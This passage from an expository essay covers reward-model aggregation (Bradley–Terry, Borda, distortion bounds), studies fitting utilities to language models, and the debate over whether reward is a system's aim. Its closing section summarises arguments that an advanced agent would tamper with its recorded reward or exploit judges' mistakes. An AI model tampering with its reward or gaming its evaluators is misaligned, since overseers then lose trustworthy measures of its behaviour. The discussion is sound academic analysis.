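The pooled choices favour B, as the sum does, when β is below about 11, and they favour A when it is higher. People with a mild preference sometimes pick the other answer, and these slips are the only sign in the data that the preference is mild. If all three judges always picked the answer they preferred, the data would amount to a majority vote.

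### Adding utilities across people

People have long disputed whether the numbers 0.1 and 1 can share a unit. Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, gives the example of someone with a spare ticket to a Mozart concert who wonders which friend would enjoy it most. The economist Lionel Robbins, among others, had argued that such comparisons are meaningless because we cannot observe other people's minds. Harsanyi replied that we can estimate another person's utility from their situation and what we know of their tastes, upbringing and experience. Such estimates may be wrong, especially for people from a very different background, but that does not make them meaningless. He conceded that we may be unable to judge some cases, such as how much others really enjoy a kind of abstract art that we do not.

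In *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, the economist Yew-Kwang Ng also defends comparing utility between people, using Francis Edgeworth's idea of the smallest increase in happiness a person can notice. Bradley–Terry scores resemble Edgeworth's measure because their unit depends on how reliably people can tell which answer is better. But a person can easily notice a spelling mistake in an answer without being noticeably less happy with it.

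Harsanyi's theorem of 1955 gives a reason for adding utilities once we have them. In Greaves's statement, it has three conditions:

- For each person, the ranking of lotteries by how good they are for that person satisfies the axioms of expected utility.
- The ranking of lotteries by how good they are overall satisfies them too.
- If one lottery is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall.

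It follows that overall goodness is a weighted sum of people's utilities, *w₁u₁* + *w₂u₂* + … + *wₙuₙ*, with every weight above zero.

To see why, suppose each person's expected utility is the same under two lotteries. By the third condition, the lotteries are equally good overall, so overall utility can depend only on the list of individual utilities. Tossing a coin to choose between two lotteries averages each person's expected utility and, by the second condition, the overall utility. A function that preserves averages must be a weighted sum, plus a constant that doesn't affect choices. The weights are positive because making one person better off and nobody worse off must be an improvement. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) proves that a sum is still approximately right when the conditions nearly hold.

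The theorem doesn't determine the weights. With equal weights, B is better for the three judges by 1 to 0.2. If the third judge has a weight of 0.1, A is better by 0.2 to 0.1. Since the unit of each person's utility is arbitrary, no choice that any of the three could make would show which weights are right. Greaves accepts this criticism, and says that Harsanyi established at most a weighted form of utilitarianism. (Whether these utilities measure how well people's lives go is the separate dispute between Harsanyi and Sen.)

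The economist Peter Diamond questioned the second condition in 1967, because independence implies that tossing a coin between two people with equal claims is no better than picking one of them. Machina's example of the mother with one treat raises the same problem.

People who value equality for its own sake have reason to reject the third condition. Suppose that under one policy a fair coin flip determines which of two people does well and which does badly, and under another it determines whether both do well or both do badly. Each person has the same prospects under both policies, so the condition implies that the policies are equally good, but only the second always leaves the two people equal.

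Philippe Mongin and Claude d'Aspremont objected that people deserve deference about their tastes but not about facts. The objection applies to reward models because, if every judge wrongly believes that a vitamin cures an infection, they may unanimously prefer the answer that recommends the vitamin.

John Rawls rejected summing welfare across people. Harsanyi had argued that a rational person with an equal chance of being anyone in society would want the highest total, but Rawls thought that people who did not know their own position would protect the worst-off. *What is the general Welfare?* (2025) notes that critics doubt whether anyone can know that all rational people would accept either principle. Applying Harsanyi's principle requires knowing whose gain is larger, while applying Rawls's requires knowing who is worse off to begin with.

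### Giving everyone the same range

One way to fix the weights is to give each person's worst option a utility of 0 and their best a utility of 1. Peitler and Schlag (2024) derive two versions of this rule in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* and illustrate the problem with an example from Pearce. Four of five children prefer option *x* because it gives them 1,001 toys each, while option *y* gives them 1,000. The fifth child has a fatal illness, which *y* cures and *x* does not.

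In one version of the rule, the range covers everything that could happen, including the death of each of the other four children. One more toy is then a tiny fraction of each child's range, and *y* wins easily. In the other version, the range covers only the available options. If these are just *x* and *y*, each of the four healthy children gives *x* a 1 and *y* a 0, so *x* wins by 4 to 1 and the fifth child dies. The result depends on which possibilities set the ends of the scale. Somebody would have to choose those possibilities for each judge of a chatbot's answers. Both versions also give a person who cares little about anything as much influence as a person with a great deal at stake.

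### Why the Borda winner gets the highest reward

Pooled comparisons behave differently when there are more than two answers. Suppose five people choose without errors. Three rank the answers A, B, C from best to worst, and two rank them B, C, A.

| Answer | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% | 0.31 |
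| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% | −1.24 |

A majority prefers A to each of the others, but B gets the highest score. The average in the table is the Borda score, named after the eighteenth-century mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda. It is the chance that an answer beats a randomly drawn rival. Halpern and colleagues set out the proof that Bradley–Terry training ranks answers in exactly this order, provided that data are unlimited and each answer can have any score. At the best fit, a small change in an answer's score no longer improves the predictions, which happens when its predicted average win rate equals its actual one:

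Borda score of *y* = average over rivals *z* of 1 / (1 + e^(*r*(*z*) − *r*(*y*)))

The right-hand side increases with *r*(*y*), so an answer with a higher Borda score must have a higher reward. No rewards could match all three win rates in the table. The fitted rewards imply that B beats A 58% of the time, although A actually wins 60%, because they must also account for B's perfect record against C.

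Without C, A would get a higher reward than B, so including C has reversed their order even though everyone considers C worse than B. Adding near-copies of C would increase B's advantage. Language models produce many answers that differ only in wording, so the number of near-copies may be an accident of how developers sampled the answers. Procaccia and colleagues proposed correcting for this by giving less weight to answers that are similar to many others.

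Borda scores favour answers that are acceptable to nearly everyone. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes Borda scoring as smoothing over sharp disagreement, and critics complain that it rewards blandness. Whether B is the better choice depends on how strong the preferences are. B has the higher total if three people barely prefer A and two find it useless, but A may well have the higher total if the three find A excellent and B nearly worthless.

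Developers can change the rule, and so the winner, without meaning to. Many collect several judgements of each pair and keep only the majority's choice. According to Halpern and colleagues, this favours the answer that wins the most majority contests, which here is A. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a result that training also follows the majority if each comparison has only one judge.

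A real reward model also has to score all answers with one set of parameters, so it cannot set each answer's score separately. Luise Ge and colleagues proved that some reward models can therefore rank answer B above answer A even when every judge prefers A, because this improves the fit to other comparisons.

### How much welfare is at stake

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how much average utility such rules can lose. They assume each person's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and people choose by the Bradley–Terry formula with the same β. A rule's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the highest average utility any answer could achieve to the average utility of what the rule selects. A distortion of 2 means people might get only half the average utility that was possible.

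If each person makes one comparison, no rule can guarantee a distortion below

*D* = (β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

and the Borda rule's distortion is at most *D*².

| β | Chance of picking an answer worth 1 over one worth 0 | Lowest distortion any rule can guarantee | Upper limit for Borda |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.5 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5 | 25 |

For large β, Borda's true worst case lies somewhere between β and a multiple of β².

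The lower limit comes from a case where a minority has a strong preference and the majority has a weak preference the other way. With β = 5, suppose that 9.2% of people value one special answer at 1 and all others at 0. Everyone else values the special answer at 0 and all others at 0.04. The minority almost always picks the special answer, and the majority picks it 45% of the time, so it wins exactly half of its comparisons, as every other answer does. The special answer has an average utility of 0.092, compared with 0.036 for the others, but the comparisons can't be used to identify it. With enough answers to choose from, any rule will probably fail to select it.

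These are worst cases and don't measure how much a typical chatbot loses. But the loss can be much greater when training also penalises drifting from the original model. Gölz and colleagues construct an example with three answers, and setting β to 10 gives it concrete numbers. Of every thousand people, 999 value answer *c* at 1, *a* at 0.1 and *b* at 0. The remaining person values *b* at 1 and the others at 0. Practically all comparisons are against *c*, so *a* and *b* almost always lose. But *b* wins about 0.10% of the time because of its one supporter, while *a* wins only about 0.06%, so *b* gets the higher reward.

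If the original model almost never writes *c*, the penalty keeps the trained model from writing it often, which leaves *a* and *b*. The trained model learns to write *b*, although the average utility of *a* is about 100 times as high. In such cases the possible loss grows exponentially with β. The example works only if the comparisons come from a very different mix of answers than the original model writes. Gölz and colleagues leave open how large the loss can be when the two mixes are the same.

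Nash learning from human feedback avoids this failure by not using scores. It looks for a random mix of answers that does at least as well as any other permitted mix when people compare the two. Gölz and colleagues prove that, with or without the penalty, its distortion never exceeds *D*, which is the best guarantee possible for any rule that gets one comparison per person.

Asking each person for more than one comparison also helps. With only one each, developers cannot distinguish a population that is indifferent between two answers from one split evenly between strong supporters of each. Halpern and colleagues report that, under some further assumptions, two comparisons per person are enough to work out how preferences vary across the population. Developers could then maximise something other than the sum of people's utilities, such as the product. An answer worth 2 to everyone has the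 same sum as one worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the other half, but a higher product.

These methods still get the unit of each person's utility from how consistently that person chooses. If one person chooses consistently and another does not, the first person's mild preferences will look like strong ones and count for more in the sum.

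## Utilities fitted to language models: whether trained systems maximise expected value

Training a language model with a reward model makes high-scoring answers more likely, but it does not guarantee that the trained model ranks outcomes by their probability-weighted value, or even ranks them consistently. The reward model scores essays, recipes and computer code, and seldom scores a choice between a sure thing and a gamble.

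Researchers offer a trained model many pairs of outcomes, fit utilities to its choices and check whether the utility of a gamble equals the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' utilities, as expected utility theory requires. In these studies, a model "prefers" one outcome to another if it picks the first more often, regardless of what happens inside the model.

### From choices to a scale

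For *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 short descriptions of states of the world, such as receiving a kayak or global poverty falling by 10%. They showed a model two descriptions at a time and asked which it would prefer, allowing only the answers A and B. They usually asked each question ten times, and in both orders. Since 500 outcomes form almost 125,000 pairs, they concentrated on pairs whose outcomes seemed almost equally preferred or that included outcomes they had rarely compared.

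A model does not always give the same answer to the same question. The Thurstonian model, named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone, therefore gives each outcome a bell curve of utilities instead of a single number. It treats each choice as if the language model drew one number from each curve and picked the outcome with the higher draw. If outcome *x* has mean utility μ(*x*) and variance σ²(*x*), then

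*P*(*x* beats *y*) = Φ((μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)))

Φ uses the normal curve to convert a gap into a probability. Φ(0) is 50%, Φ(1) is 84% and Φ(2) is 98%. Fitting the model involves finding the means and variances that best match the observed choices. The formula is similar to the Bradley–Terry model.

Suppose every variance is 0.5, so the number under the root is 1, and a model picks $100 over receiving nothing 98% of the time. Their utilities then differ by about 2, so we can set receiving nothing at −1 and $100 at 1. A coin toss between the two should have a utility of 0.5 × (−1) + 0.5 × 1 = 0. To test this, we treat the toss as a separate outcome and have the model choose between it and the others. If the model picks the toss over receiving nothing 84% of the time, the toss has a fitted utility of about 0, as predicted. If it does so only 69% of the time, the fitted utility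 is about −0.5, so the prediction is off by 0.5.

The distances on this scale come from how consistently the model chooses, whereas those on von Neumann and Morgenstern's scale come from gambles. The two scales need not agree, so a discrepancy doesn't prove that a model violates the axioms. A model as cautious as Ben, who wanted an 80% chance of a cure, could satisfy all four axioms and still give the coin toss a utility of −0.5.

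### The gap in larger models

Mazeika and colleagues tested 18 open-source and 5 proprietary models. The average gap between a lottery's fitted utility and the probability-weighted average utility of its outcomes was smaller in models that scored higher on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The same was true of "implicit" lotteries, where the model has to supply the probabilities itself. For instance, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election should equal the average utility of the possible Democratic winners, weighted by their chances. For implicit lotteries, the correlation between MMLU score and the gap was about −0.68, which is a clear trend across models but doesn't mean that the gap disappears.

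Other results support the same conclusion. The share of sampled triples with circular preferences fell below 1% in the largest models. In 20 small two-step processes, larger models valued intermediate states more consistently with their likely outcomes, but this pattern did not hold when the researchers substituted unrealistic probabilities. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with their highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

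The models' choices over time fit the standard return less well. GPT-4o's choices between $1,000 now and other sums up to five years later followed a hyperbolic curve, in which the value of a delayed sum is divided by 1 + *k* × delay. With *k* = 0.1 per month, a sum keeps 45% of its value after one year and 14% after five. No constant discount factor γ can reproduce this curve, because one that left 45% after one year would leave only 2% after five.

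### Better versions that win less often

A utility that fits one set of choices may fail on new ones. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) took outcomes from the same list and wrote three weaker and three stronger versions of each. They checked the resulting sets of seven, kept 100, and compared every version with 30 other statements, 20 times each. If a model prefers an outcome to some statement, it should choose a better version of that outcome over the same statement at least as often.

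Across 16 model configurations, the average results seem to conflict:

- When a model compared two steps of the same ladder directly, it picked the better one 97.3% of the time.
- A step's position on the ladder helped predict held-out choices. The predictions scored 0.92 on a measure where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.66 after the researchers shuffled the positions.
- Only 59.5% of the seven-step sequences had no dip, meaning that a better version never won less often than a worse one.

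The last test is strict, since even a fall from 50% to 48% fails it, and most sequences rose overall. But Ajayi and colleagues minimised the randomness in the models' answers, so chance is unlikely to explain most of the dips. If a dip isn't due to chance, no fixed utility can fit the choices.

They found no steady improvement with size. Among the GPT-5.4 models without reasoning, 25.3% of sequences had no dip for the smallest model, 54.1% for the middle one and 41.3% for the largest. Letting the models reason before answering raised these figures to 58.2%, 74.3% and 58.6%. This doesn't directly contradict the earlier trend, because the tests differ and companies often train small models on the output of large ones, which obscures the effect of size.

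The gain from reasoning may also be smaller than it looks, because a completely flat sequence passes the test. Reasoning reduced the share of sequences with a reliable trend in all three GPT-5.4 models, from 77.2% to 66.3% in the largest. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score, 80.1%, but its average curves were notably flat.

### Testing the four axioms

In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested each axiom of expected utility separately on several families of models, including Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Olmo 3. They compared versions that reason before answering with versions that do not.

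| Axiom | Example of a test | What counts against the model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | $100 today or $105 tomorrow, asked in both orders | A choice that changes with the order, or a refusal to compare |
| Transitivity | Lying to save a life, staying silent and telling a fatal truth, compared in pairs | A circle of preferences |
| Continuity | $20 for certain, or a gamble between $30 and $10 whose odds improve in steps of five points | Switching between the options more than once |
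| Independence | Two options, then the same two mixed with a common third | A reversed preference |

The reasoning versions satisfied the axioms more often in every family. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) describes the result as "widespread violations" that additional reasoning substantially reduces.

Failing these tests is more informative than passing them. In the continuity and independence tests, the prompt told the model to maximise its monetary gain. One independence question offered a 67% chance of $30 or a 67% chance of $20, with $10 otherwise in both cases. The first option is plainly better, so a model that chooses the second cannot reliably follow the instruction. Choosing the first shows only that the model can follow it, and the same model might still give Allais's answers if the prompt left the goal open. The continuity test checks whether a model responds sensibly to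 improving odds. It can't establish continuity because, as Andrews observes, such axioms have no content for a finite set of options.

In a separate experiment without such an instruction, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 with reasoning switched from a sure sum to a gamble almost exactly where the gamble's expected payment became higher. Bernoulli rejected choosing by expected payment as a rule for people because it treats money as if it were utility. A prompt telling the model to act afraid was enough to make it almost never gamble.

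### Attitudes to risk in work contracts

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) used a task in which the models estimated the probabilities themselves. They offered each model 512 sequences of nine programming contracts. A correct program earned $1 and an incorrect one cost $1. Before each contract, the model stated its chance of success and then accepted or declined. The researchers chose the contracts so that a model could complete half of them, and accepting every contract would therefore earn nothing on average.

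For each level of profit so far, *w*, they looked for the stated chance of success above which the model accepted. At that threshold *p*, accepting and declining are equally good, so

*p* × *u*(*w* + 1) + (1 − *p*) × *u*(*w* − 1) = *u*(*w*)

This is the standard gamble again, with the model supplying both the probability and the decision. Suppose the threshold is 60% at every level of profit. Setting *u*(0) = 0 and *u*(1) = 1 gives 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × *u*(−1) = 0, so *u*(−1) = −1.5. Losing a dollar is therefore 1.5 times as bad as gaining one is good. At a profit of $1, the same calculation gives *u*(2) = 1.67, so the second dollar adds only 0.67. Repeating it at other levels of profit gives the rest of the utility function.

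Every model followed such thresholds closely, and every fitted utility rose with profit and was risk-averse. Barkan and colleagues conclude that the models' decisions were approximately rational given their estimates. But those estimates were too high, so the decisions were often poor. GPT-4.1 kept accepting too many contracts and made almost no profit, while Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept about half and did much better.

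The aversion to risk has other possible explanations. The prompt included instructions to maximise profit, which implies a threshold of 50%, but also to decline contracts unless confident and to treat past failures as signs of overconfidence. A model that puts its chance of success at 60% but acts as if it were 50% would look risk-averse here, even if it were only correcting its estimate. Choices alone cannot distinguish these explanations, because the method assumes that models act on their stated probabilities.

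In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) had twelve models choose between investments, giving them each investment's average return and standard deviation. The models answered with a single token (a word or piece of a word). All twelve were risk-averse, but the degree varied with the company that made them. Buchanan and Foster could also set one open model's attitude to risk precisely by training it further on chosen targets. A model's caution may therefore be a default that its owner can change.

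### Incentives that make no difference

If fitted utilities describe what a model is trying to achieve, they should affect its work. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) fitted utilities for seven models over outcomes such as saving 1,000 people of a given nationality or 60 giant pandas. The utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average.

The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and translated texts from Chinese. The prompt described a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund an outcome if the model's work won. In one version, the outcome came from the top third of the model's own ranking, and in the other from the bottom third. Three other language models judged the two pieces without seeing the promises. The researchers also varied the prompts in ways unrelated to the fitted utilities.

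| First version compared with second | First version judged better | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| High-utility or low-utility outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Urged to make an effort or not | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| Called "world-class" or "skilled" | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful outcome or none stated | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

The high-utility outcome did not reliably help any of the seven models on any of the four tasks. Urging the models to make an effort helped in 25 of the 28 model-task combinations.

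If effort had no downside, an expected-value maximiser would do its best for any outcome worth having, so its work would be equally good for better and worse outcomes. But the models were not doing their best, since their work improved when they were urged to do better. They produced no better work even to save 1,000 lives than for a competition with no stated outcome. Larger gaps in utility between the outcomes made no difference, nor did letting the models reason before writing essays.

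The models may not have believed the sponsor's promise at all. They did worse work when the outcomes were harmful, so they were not ignoring the text, but companies train models to avoid harmful requests, and that training could explain the effect even if the models did not believe the promise. Zhou and Ackerman also cite a study by Katarina Slama and colleagues (2026), in which preferences predicted models' advice on donations and some of their refusals but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks. Fitted utilities may therefore predict how models answer other questions about which option is better, but not how much effort they make.

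Fitted utilities do not reliably carry over to other choices. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compared models' answers to standard preference questions with their moves in strategic games. The answers implied more concern for the partner's payoff and for the environment than the moves did. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) compared the values that 24 models stated with their choices in described situations. The match improved when models could say that they had no view about a value. When they could also decline to choose, many declined, and the correlation fell to about zero or below. Forcing a model to choose between A and B can thus make it express a preference when it would otherwise have expressed none.

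Most of these studies tested models that newer ones have since overtaken. The strongest models named here are GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Zhou and Ackerman left out the leading models of the time because of their cost. Systems released in late 2026 may behave differently.

### Orderly answers without a stable goal

A model's answers depend partly on the order of the options. When GPT-4o had no firm preference, it tended to answer A whichever outcome was listed there, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer B. Mazeika and colleagues averaged over both orders, which turns such answers into a 50–50 split, and the fitted utilities then predicted held-out choices much better. They conclude that models express indifference this way. Averaging keeps position from distorting the utilities, but a model making a real decision usually sees the options in only one order. Buchanan and Foster found that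 the value a model attached to an option could change when they moved it or added a third option that was clearly worse than one of the others. The ranking usually stayed the same, so these effects matter mainly when a model values two options almost equally.

GPT-4o's utilities remained similar when Mazeika and colleagues translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, relabelled the options or placed the question within pages of software code. Wording that changes the situation has a larger effect than these superficial changes. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026), models chose between a premium product and an ordinary one, and the average model was more than twice as likely to choose the premium one when the prompt suggested pleasure instead of practical use. Describing the purchase as a special treat had the largest effect.

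People's choices shift in the same direction, which suggests a third explanation. Language models first learn to predict human writing, and people generally write as if more money is better than less and fewer deaths are better than more. A system that continued such text well would give orderly answers without pursuing anything. Ajayi and colleagues provide some evidence for this. They tested the base version of GLM-4.5, which was trained only to predict text. Only 10.1% of its sequences were free of dips, but a statement's position on the ladder still helped predict the model's choices on 99% of the ladders. Much of what a fitted utility captures can therefore exist before any reward training.

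People write conflicting things about religion and personal freedom, so imitation would also explain why models are less consistent on those subjects. With reasoning, 43% of sequences about religion and 39% about personal freedom had no dip, compared with 89% about life and species. Imitation would also explain why larger models from different companies have similar utilities, a similarity that Mazeika and colleagues attribute to overlapping training text.

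The researchers also found that a simple linear formula could estimate a model's utilities from its internal activity, more accurately in larger models. This rules out the possibility that the order exists only in the researchers' fit, but the model could still be imitating people, because a system that predicts what people would choose also needs some internal record of how good people think things are. Tests of behaviour, such as the writing competition, are better at distinguishing a goal from imitation, since a goal should influence what a system does even when it isn't asked to compare outcomes.

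### A penalty for breaking the axioms

In February 2026, Andrews proposed using the axioms to train models as well as to test them. A representation theorem gives the exact conditions under which a utility function can explain a set of choices. A computer can therefore measure how far a model's answers are from meeting those conditions and penalise the gap during training, without anyone labelling the right answers.

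The simplest version concerns beliefs. If a model gives a 60% chance of rain and a 60% chance of no rain, a bettor can stake half a unit against each at the model's odds. Whatever the weather, the bettor wins 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 on one bet and loses 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 on the other. The certain profit of 0.1 is the penalty, which is zero only when the probabilities are consistent.

A second version has the model divide a budget between goods at changing prices, and penalises choices that no single ranking of the goods could explain. A third tests beliefs and preferences together. The model buys claims that each pay out in one possible state of the world, such as rain or sun, and one set of probabilities and one utility function must explain all its purchases. Andrews found no previous test of this kind on language models, and reports no experiments with any of the penalties.

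A model could avoid the third penalty without weighing anything, by always spending the same amount on each claim. Its purchases would then exactly match those of someone with Bernoulli's logarithmic utility who thinks all the states equally likely. It would avoid the penalty even if it had just said that rain was almost certain, unless the designer also checked its purchases against its stated beliefs. Andrews acknowledges that a perfectly consistent model could have terrible aims. The proposal also tests consistency within one assigned role at a time, such as weather forecaster, so it would not by itself give a model the same goal in every role.

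### Reward as a signal and reward as an aim

None of this shows what a system trained by reward is trying to achieve, if anything. Alex Turner argued in *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022) that such a system need not be pursuing reward. In common training methods, reward is a number that the learning algorithm uses to adjust the network so that whatever produced a good result becomes more likely to happen again. The network may never receive that number as an input. It learns whatever habits or aims led to the rewarded behaviour, and these need not include any idea of reward.

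An experiment by Lauro Langosco and colleagues (2022) shows that an agent's goals can differ from the reward it was trained on. The researchers trained agents in a video game in which a coin always lay at the far right of the level. When they moved the coin, the agents often ran past it to the right-hand end. Going right, getting the coin and getting reward had all earned the same return in training, so training did not favour any one of these aims. Mazeika and colleagues draw the same distinction for chatbots, writing that reward models "should not be conflated with an LLM's own internal values".

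The opposing view is that capable systems will come to pursue reward itself. Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argued in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022) that an agent planning for reward would have to consider whether its reward depends on the state of the world that the designer cares about or on the number that the computer records. The agent's past experience fits both possibilities, and under certain assumptions a sufficiently advanced agent would test the second by interfering with the number.

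This argument assumes an agent that already plans for reward, and Turner disputes that assumption. A further argument is that training would produce such an agent. Human judges and reward models make mistakes, and an answer that exploits a mistake scores higher than an honest one. Training therefore favours a system that tracks the score wherever the score differs from what the designer wanted. Turner replies that training can strengthen only behaviour that occurs, so a system that never tries to exploit the score will not learn to pursue it.

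So the disagreement is partly about how often training produces such attempts. Longer and more varied training should produce more of them. Fitted utilities are poor evidence either way, because the studies offered models kayaks, policies and saved lives, but never a higher score in training. A system that did pursue its score would have reason to give whatever answers its judges liked, and a utility fitted to those answers would describe the judges' preferences.
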